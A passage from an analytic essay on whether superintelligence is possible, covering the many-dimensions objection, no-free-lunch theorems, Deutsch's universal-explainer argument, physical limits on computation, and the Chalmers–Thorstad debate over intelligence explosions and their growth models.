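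A reader of the blog objected that everyone knows the component skills of center field, whereas nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. This matters because the definition says "practically all". Suppose a machine's only weakness was counting overlapping objects in pictures. One examiner might list this as one ability in a thousand, while another might split it into hundreds, such as counting keys and counting mugs. The definition therefore has a vague boundary, but it can still have clear cases, as the word "bald" does. A machine that did better work than the best people in every science and profession would clearly be superintelligent even if it miscounted keys. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept this, since they treat such a system as unlikely rather than meaningless.

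### No free lunch

Kelly supports his engineering claim with the maxim that "you cannot optimize every dimension". On his view, a mind that does everything would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that an AI that is good at everything is not feasible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem.

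Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with breakfast. Each morning someone gets a bowl of oatmeal and predicts from the previous days whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Three days can go in eight ways. Consider two prediction rules that both start by guessing T. "Repeat" then predicts that each day will be like the day before, and "Switch" predicts the opposite. The table gives the number of wrong predictions:

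| Rule | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Switch | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

Each rule is wrong in 12 of its 24 predictions. The same is true of every other possible rule, because any prediction for a given morning is wrong in half of the sequences that are still possible. David Wolpert and others proved more generally in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen.

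This average gives every sequence the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, since past breakfasts would then be no more useful for predicting the next one than past coin tosses are for predicting the next toss. Now suppose one cook makes every breakfast and is either always good or always bad, so only TTT and NNN can happen. Over those two sequences, Repeat makes one mistake in six predictions and Switch makes five.

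Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, likewise writes that the theorems do not recommend giving all problems equal weight. How well a method works depends on how well it suits the problems it meets. He adds that the fact that real problems are not a uniform sample does not by itself justify any particular method, since the method might suit the wrong problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that search methods tie if and only if all the problems are equally likely and shuffling the values in any of them produces another problem in the set. They think that problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition.

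Evidence also suggests that very different real problems have something in common that one method can use. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Nearly all possible data are patternless. Among strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more digits shorter than itself. Real data usually have much shorter descriptions because they contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks designed for photographs on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks learned from these too, although the tables have no spatial structure.

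Wolpert would answer that a preference for simple patterns is another assumption about the world. That is true, but people make it too. The theorem applies to every learner, including the human brain, so it gives no reason to think machines must fall short of people.

That leaves the ordinary trade-off that a specialist usually beats a generalist with the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match the best specialist at either. But a superintelligence has to outperform people, not the best specialized machines. A world-class decathlete loses to specialists in most events but still beats nearly everyone else at all ten. A machine can also have far more resources than a person. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data center uses millions of times as much power.

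Kelly points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But software is easier to combine than hardware. A crane cannot do a lathe's job, but one computer can run a chess program and a translation program and use whichever one a task requires. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some AI models already send different inputs to different specialized parts.

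### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's coauthors, had argued this more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. As an example, he said people play chess badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

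Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people, with the time, memory and attention they actually have, can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

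LeCun and Hassabis could both be right, since LeCun is talking about what people can do within their limits and Hassabis about what they could learn without those limits. Neither view counts against superintelligence. If human abilities are a narrow set that evolution shaped for survival, a machine has fewer abilities to surpass. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do. They object to the word "general" and to the idea of one system that does everything, but not to the idea of machines outdoing people.

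### Supersized machines

A few weeks before Kelly's essay came out, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), a group that included several AI researchers, parodied this kind of argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. They give seven "proofs" that no machine will ever be larger than a person. In one, they say "human-level largeness" could mean height, volume, weight, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since there are infinitely many such measures, they conclude that every machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others, so predictions of supersized machines are "not even wrong". In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts appear to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

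Size can be measured in many ways, but a cargo ship is larger than a person by any measure anyone would use. It is therefore a mistake to assume that nothing can rank higher on all the measures that matter just because there are many measures. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless depends on the same mistake.

Size and intelligence differ in other ways, though. Doubling all of a machine's dimensions multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so the usual measures of size rise together. Nobody knows of a similar way to raise every cognitive ability at once. Readers also know that the parody's conclusion is false because they have seen large machines, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The parody therefore succeeds against Kelly's conceptual claim but not his engineering claim.

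### How uneven AI is now

In November 2026, the month in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that most people find easy. They gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar ones. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer every question in a group correctly four times, the average for these five fell to 86%.

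Some drop was inevitable, because a model that was right 97% of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

The mistakes fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of strange intelligence. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). Extra reasoning raised the share of mathematical groups that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got completely right from 55% to 97.5%, but the share of visual groups only from 67% to 70%.

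The exam does not show that the best models are worse than people at easy questions in general. Oran Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Even so, the best models were right more often than people, who scored 90.8% when they tried one question from each group without calculators or other aids. Nobody tested how consistent people are. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much clearer deficit on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. The best of its six models solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96%.

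Some of these weaknesses are shrinking quickly. On *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 74% of the visual groups completely right, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra got 90%. If other abilities improve in the same way, it will become harder to defend Kelly's prediction that no single system will do everything better than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast of savants will look more plausible if new weaknesses keep turning up as old ones disappear.

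The many-dimensions argument rules out a single, non-arbitrary number for intelligence. This is a problem for predictions of an intelligence explosion, which depend on some quantity that grows. It also means there may be no particular day when AI becomes smarter than people. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions. That process could still end in superintelligence, and Schneider warns that anyone waiting for AI to become humanlike first might be caught off guard.

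## Deutsch: the claim that no mind could understand what humans cannot

Kelly and Schwitzgebel divide intelligence into many abilities. The physicist David Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations matters more than all the others, and that people already have it in full. He expects machines to have it one day too, so he has no doubt that AGI is possible. But he denies that any mind, natural or artificial, could understand something that people could never understand.

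### Universal explainers

Deutsch made his case for AGI in a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. His argument rests on the universality of computation, his principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. He uses "AGI" to mean a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people. The most important of these is the ability to create new explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. He considers anything with this ability a person, whatever it is made of.

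David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that nothing could surpass people in kind. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passage, which responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then part of the world would be explicable only to superhumans, and Deutsch thinks that believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the Greek gods. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood, and guesses that every true AI would be one too.

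Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and Deutsch's argument rules out only one of them:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so that together they far outperform any existing group.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

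The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge illustrated the difference between speed and quality in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Deutsch denies that anything could surpass people the way people surpass dogs. He has no objection in principle to the other two forms, and wrote in 2012 that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people.

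### From universality to equality

In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, Deutsch argued that the brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that its speed and memory allow. Special hardware would make no difference, he said. If some minds had a module for mathematical insight, for example, it would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, and an artificial device could compute and send the same signals.

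Two systems can both be universal in this sense and still differ enormously in performance. A person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper could in principle repeat one second of a top supercomputer's work (10<sup>18</sup> operations), but it would take 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch's view is like calling all universal computers equally capable. Deutsch accepts that people face such practical limits. He told Patel that people could not solve some traveling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, in the age of the universe. His claim is about what people could understand without these limits, whereas the definition of superintelligence concerns what a system actually achieves.

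Universal hardware is also very common. The Game of Life, which has only a few simple rules, can carry out any computation on a large enough grid. Deutsch told Patel that even an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron. By his own account, then, apes already have suitable hardware, and people are universal explainers because of their software. This weakens the argument considerably, because Turing proved that a universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine, but nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove anything similar about explaining. Still better software might separate some other mind from people, just as software separates people from apes.

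Deutsch's answer is the other half of his dilemma, that anything permanently beyond people would be as good as supernatural. But quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees and is not supernatural, so something can be inexplicable to one kind of mind and explicable to another. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees explain nothing, whereas people have crossed a threshold that puts every explanation within reach. In his favor, people have worked out why there are infinitely many primes and that apples fall because space-time is curved. But as a reader of the forum post pointed out, any list of human successes leaves out whatever people cannot conceive of.

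Deutsch also told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible needs to explain why. This is a good rule, but it also applies to his own claim that no mind could surpass ours in kind. He said his view that all interesting problems are soluble is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

Running a program is different from understanding what it does. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The replies make sense, but the person doesn't understand them. Similarly, someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might write down a correct theory of physics and understand none of it. Another reader of the forum post gives the example of a kindergartner, who could learn all the symbol manipulations behind a piece of semiconductor physics without knowing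 what any of them were for.

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a mild case of this. Reading its 17 million lines at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years, and few readers would remember the beginning by the end. Deutsch could fairly reply that the reader lacks only time and memory. Nobody has found an idea that people clearly could not grasp with more time and memory, so neither side can prove or rule out the possibility of a quality superintelligence.

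### Speed and memory

Even if Deutsch is right that every thinking machine will be a person with the same range of ideas as any other, a faster machine would reach those ideas sooner. Einstein took about eight years to get from the first idea of general relativity to the finished theory. The same mind running 1,000 times faster would need about three days. Bostrom calculates that a mind running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

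Machines also have advantages in memory and copying, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists in detail. People can keep only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, while today's language models can take in several books in seconds. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. An AI that had learned as much could be copied with all its memories, and the copies could keep sharing what each one learned.

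Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work. Two hundred copies of one expert, each running 1,000 times faster than a person, could do as much work in one year. The comparison assumes that the copies can divide up the work and never wait for experiments, but not that any of them has a thought that a human could not have.

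In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) calls it a "fallacy" to think AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. He says the same technology will speed up human thought and can make people and machines equal in speed and memory.

Giving someone a faster computer does not do this, because it speeds up only the work that the person hands over. If a task takes 54 minutes of calculation and six minutes of thought, even an infinitely fast computer makes it only ten times quicker. An AI can run entirely on the faster computer. To keep up, people would have to replace or bypass neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. Deutsch suggested in 2019 that digital immortality might arrive sooner than AGI, but by the end of 2026 nobody knew how to move a human mind onto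 a computer. AI developers routinely move their models to faster chips.

Even if such upgrades worked, they would not show that superintelligence is impossible, because a person who thought a million times faster than anyone alive today would be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues compare machines with people who have the technology of a fixed date, since people could otherwise match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Deutsch's reply is about whether people would be left behind.

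Deutsch does not think today's AI is close to this. He thinks a chatbot that gets better at imitating people is not getting closer to thinking, because thinkers choose their own problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a test in a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to September 24, 2025. Suppose a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him. The AI proofs of 2026 do not meet this standard, because they settled famous questions that people had posed. But a system that could answer nearly any question better than the best experts would be superintelligent even if people always chose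 the questions.

### Physical ceilings

In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Horgan that only the laws of physics can permanently stop people from creating knowledge. Those laws limit machines too. The preprint *Superintelligence as Mathematical Abstraction* (2026) concludes that superintelligence is "physically unrealizable" because of limits in thermodynamics, information theory and combinatorics. That conclusion would follow only if the limits were close to human performance.

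The best-known limit concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. Erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. The minimum heat is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature (about 300 kelvins), this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore be enough for

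20 / (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second.

The table compares this and two other limits with rough figures for the brain. The processing estimate is Bostrom's. The storage limit is the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold.

| | Human brain | Physical limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on 20 watts | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second | 70,000 to 70 million |
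| Signal speed | up to 120 meters a second | 300 million meters a second | 2.5 million |
| Storage in an object of the brain's size and mass | about 10<sup>15</sup> bits | about 10<sup>42</sup> bits | 10<sup>27</sup> |

The first ratio is a high estimate for machines, because one useful operation may erase many bits. If each operation erased 100 bits, the limit would still be 700 to 700,000 times what the brain does. Landauer's limit also applies only to steps that erase information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid almost all erasure by running its steps reversibly, though such a machine would be slow and hard to build. A machine can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts.

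Size also causes delay, because signals take longer to cross a larger computer. The fastest nerve signals take a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimeters wide. Light travels about 375 kilometers in that time, so a machine that wide could send signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does.

Engineers may never get near these limits, especially the storage bound, which only a black hole would reach. But the limits leave room for machines far beyond the brain, so they do not rule out superintelligence.

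### Limits on every mind

Other limits concern what any mind could find out, however powerful its hardware. One comes from chaos. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the first measurements are off by *e*, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

2 × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days.

Instruments 1,000 times more precise would add only 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 20 more. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that intelligence cannot substitute for this precision. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula implies, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this might limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however good the instruments.

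Even if no mind could understand what humans cannot, a superintelligence could still forecast better than people do. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast made better ten-day weather forecasts than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and it produced each forecast in less than a minute.

Another limit comes from undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve. The halting problem is one, and Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every general question about what programs do. Raye infers that superintelligences could not in general predict one another, or even themselves, without running the program. They could still analyze many particular programs, as human programmers do. Deutsch adds that failing to predict something is different from failing to understand it. If a law of physics contained an uncomputable function, physicists could still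 write down the law and study the function's properties, even though they could not work out all its values.

Many questions also require experiments, which take time. People who take vitamins may be healthier because vitamins help or because healthy people are more likely to take them, and it may be impossible to tell which from records of who takes them. Someone has to give vitamins to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then wait. If a project needs a year of thought and a year of experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster shortens it from two years to one year and nine hours.

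A better thinker might also need fewer experiments, or run more of them at once. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, and it can now predict many others in minutes. Measuring one often took months or years. Genewein and colleagues, who list most of these limits, conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure aging.

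These limits apply to people as well as machines, so they would rule out superintelligence only if the best people were already close to them in a large share of domains. The best people are close in a few domains, such as tic-tac-toe, and good forecasters may not be far from the limit when predicting politics ten years ahead. But in mathematics, the AI proofs of 2026 show that it was possible to do a good deal better than people had managed on their own.

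## Chalmers and Thorstad on machines that improve themselves

The laws of physics allow machines far more powerful than a brain, but someone would have to design one, and people might not be clever enough. Good argued in 1965 that people only need to build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing machines. That machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, and he expected it to be built by 2000.

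Chalmers turned the idea into an argument with explicit premises in 2010. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and one of its most thorough critics, doubts that self-improvement would go nearly so fast or so far.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

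1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore exist within centuries.

Each step assumes no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers equates AI++ with superintelligence, but AI++ requires much more than greatly exceeding the best human performance in practically all domains. A machine could do far better work than any scientist without surpassing Einstein by as much as Einstein surpassed a mouse. Superintelligence could therefore be possible even if the third premise is false.

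Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could do this. Penrose denies that a computer could emulate the brain this closely, but Chalmers points out that the artificial system need not be a computer.

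The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. This is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, as Chalmers acknowledges. However rarely evolution succeeds, people could only find themselves on a planet where it did, so their existence doesn't show that success was likely.

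Whether the second premise is true depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond some point a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

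For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence goes up, skill at designing intelligent systems goes up in proportion. If each machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 50 generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument.

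The argument does not need a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel say does not exist. It works if one ability, such as programming, helps a system create successors that are better at it, and if other important abilities improve too. But a machine could keep getting better at programming without getting much better at diplomacy.

### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by where the process would fail. He reserves the word "defeater" for the situational and motivational kinds. His categories correspond fairly well to the different meanings of "superintelligence will not happen":

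| Obstacle | Example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits | Nothing can be much more intelligent than people | Superintelligence is impossible in principle |
| Structural: no takeoff, or diminishing returns | People cannot build anything smarter than themselves, or gains shrink with each generation | It may be infeasible, at least by this route |
| Correlation | Programming ability explodes, but other abilities do not follow | An explosion need not produce superintelligence |
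| Situational defeater | War, or a shortage of energy or money | It is impractical while the situation lasts |
| Motivational defeater | People lose interest, or governments prevent it | It is unwanted |

People sometimes reject good things and build harmful ones, so "unwanted" is not quite the same as "undesirable". Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind of obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

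### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He objects to the growth rates this claim assumes, but does not argue that such growth is physically impossible. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His objection leaves open whether ordinary research could produce superintelligence more slowly.

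Thorstad first points out how unusual such growth would be. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, it rises that much in under 18 months and becomes infinite soon afterward. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since rapid growth usually slows down. In 1960, for example, a famous model of population growth predicted that the number of people on Earth, which is now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

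One reason progress slows is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easily fooled fish first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

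Bottlenecks are another reason, because the steps that nobody can speed up limit the whole process. Self-improvement also uses physical resources. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, densely packed transistors overheat, and the smallest are only about ten atoms wide. Mining, construction and power generation all take time, and it is implausible that all could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

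Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling.

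Thorstad then argues that advocates of an explosion have not overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single comparison. Turing was a somewhat better designer than an average person, but he helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but designed no computers. Bostrom had inferred from Moore's law that chips got easier to improve as they got better, but this assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant, when it had grown enormously.

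The writer Ted Chiang gives a more intuitive reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. If intelligent people could make others more intelligent, he argues, people with an IQ of 160 should be able to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, and none can. Chiang says this does not prove an explosion is impossible. The comparison is also weak because programmers rewrite software every day, but nobody knows how to rewrite a brain.

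### How strong are these reasons?

Thorstad makes a good case against an explosion that takes days or months and has no limit. His objection to extraordinary growth is much weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as one possible threshold. A hundredfold increase over 30 years requires growth of about 17% a year, which is fast but not unheard of in technology.

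The evidence about chess is also ambiguous. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo, the usual measure of players' strength, is a logarithmic scale. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Progress that looks linear in Elo is therefore exponential in odds, and it is unclear which measure is the natural one. Chalmers had already warned that his argument would succeed on some scales and fail on others. Still, linear progress in Elo was enough to take computers from beating novices to beating every human player, and slow growth does not prevent superintelligence if it continues for long enough.

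Readers raised other objections in the comments on Harris's summary of the paper. One asked why bottlenecks had not stopped machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. Another pointed out that AI developers can often work around a shortage, for example by using extra computing power to generate data. A third cited economic models in which growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find, because a richer economy can build more AI workers. One reply said that Thorstad never presented diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of several reasons for doubt, and that the other side must show that its growth assumptions are strong enough.

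### Two series

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether gains shrink or grow. Suppose an AI system has a capability of 100 and designs a successor that scores 110, a gain of 10%. Let each later gain, in points, be *q* times the one before. After *n* generations, the level is

100 + 10 × (1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *q*).

The table compares *q* = 0.8 with *q* = 1.2:

| Generations | Each gain 0.8 times the last | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
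|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 118 | 122 |
| 5 | 134 | 174 |
| 10 | 145 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 1,967 |
| 50 | 150 | about 455,000 |

The two series are hard to tell apart after two generations, but after 50, one has levelled off just below 150 and the other is thousands of times higher. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls roughly these two outcomes "fizzle" and "foom". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still never double its intelligence.

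However, a process that levels off may still rise a long way first. If each gain is 0.95 times the last, the level approaches 300, and with 0.99 it approaches 1,100. Diminishing returns therefore rule out superintelligence only if the returns diminish quickly.

The table also leaves out time. Twenty generations take five years if each lasts three months, but 40 years if each lasts two years. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered machines that halve the time needed for each new generation. If the first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Ord proves that, however large the gains per generation, capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time per generation shrinks toward zero fast enough.

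Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, since training a model or building a chip factory takes time. He expects that an explosion would accelerate until generations could get no shorter, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. This would fall short of Bostrom's model but could still make machines far more capable than people.

### Which case is AI research in?

Economists use a continuous version of this model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

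d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>.

*A* is the quality of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is the amount of research effort, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so the model already includes Thorstad's second reason.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

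*A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>.

Each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, and more time if *r* is less than 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. From the averages, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

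4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Software would then be 512 times better and improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If *λ* were instead smaller than *β* by the same amount, each doubling would take about 31% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about 12½ years. Diminishing returns slow progress in this model but never stop it.

The estimate of *λ* looks too high. In the standard theory it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew along with the workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed the same, *r* would be 0.99, just below the threshold.

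Surprisingly, Thorstad's figures for Moore's law fit the optimistic case. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain that growth rose only eighteenfold. Had the effort grown in proportion to the chips' power, as it might if the researchers were programs running on them, it would have far exceeded what was needed. But part of that effort was spending on equipment, which programs cannot supply by copying themselves, and transistor counts do not measure intelligence.

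The model also leaves out bottlenecks. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if extra researchers cannot make up for too little computing power, the process dies out. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones, so nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way.

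Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that if software is not enough, AI might also improve chip designs and chip factories, though more slowly. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, economists argue that fast enough automation could overcome bottlenecks, but that even explosive growth could take decades to become dramatic. Two researchers at the evaluation organization METR (2026) reviewed the possible bottlenecks, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

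### AI research by AI

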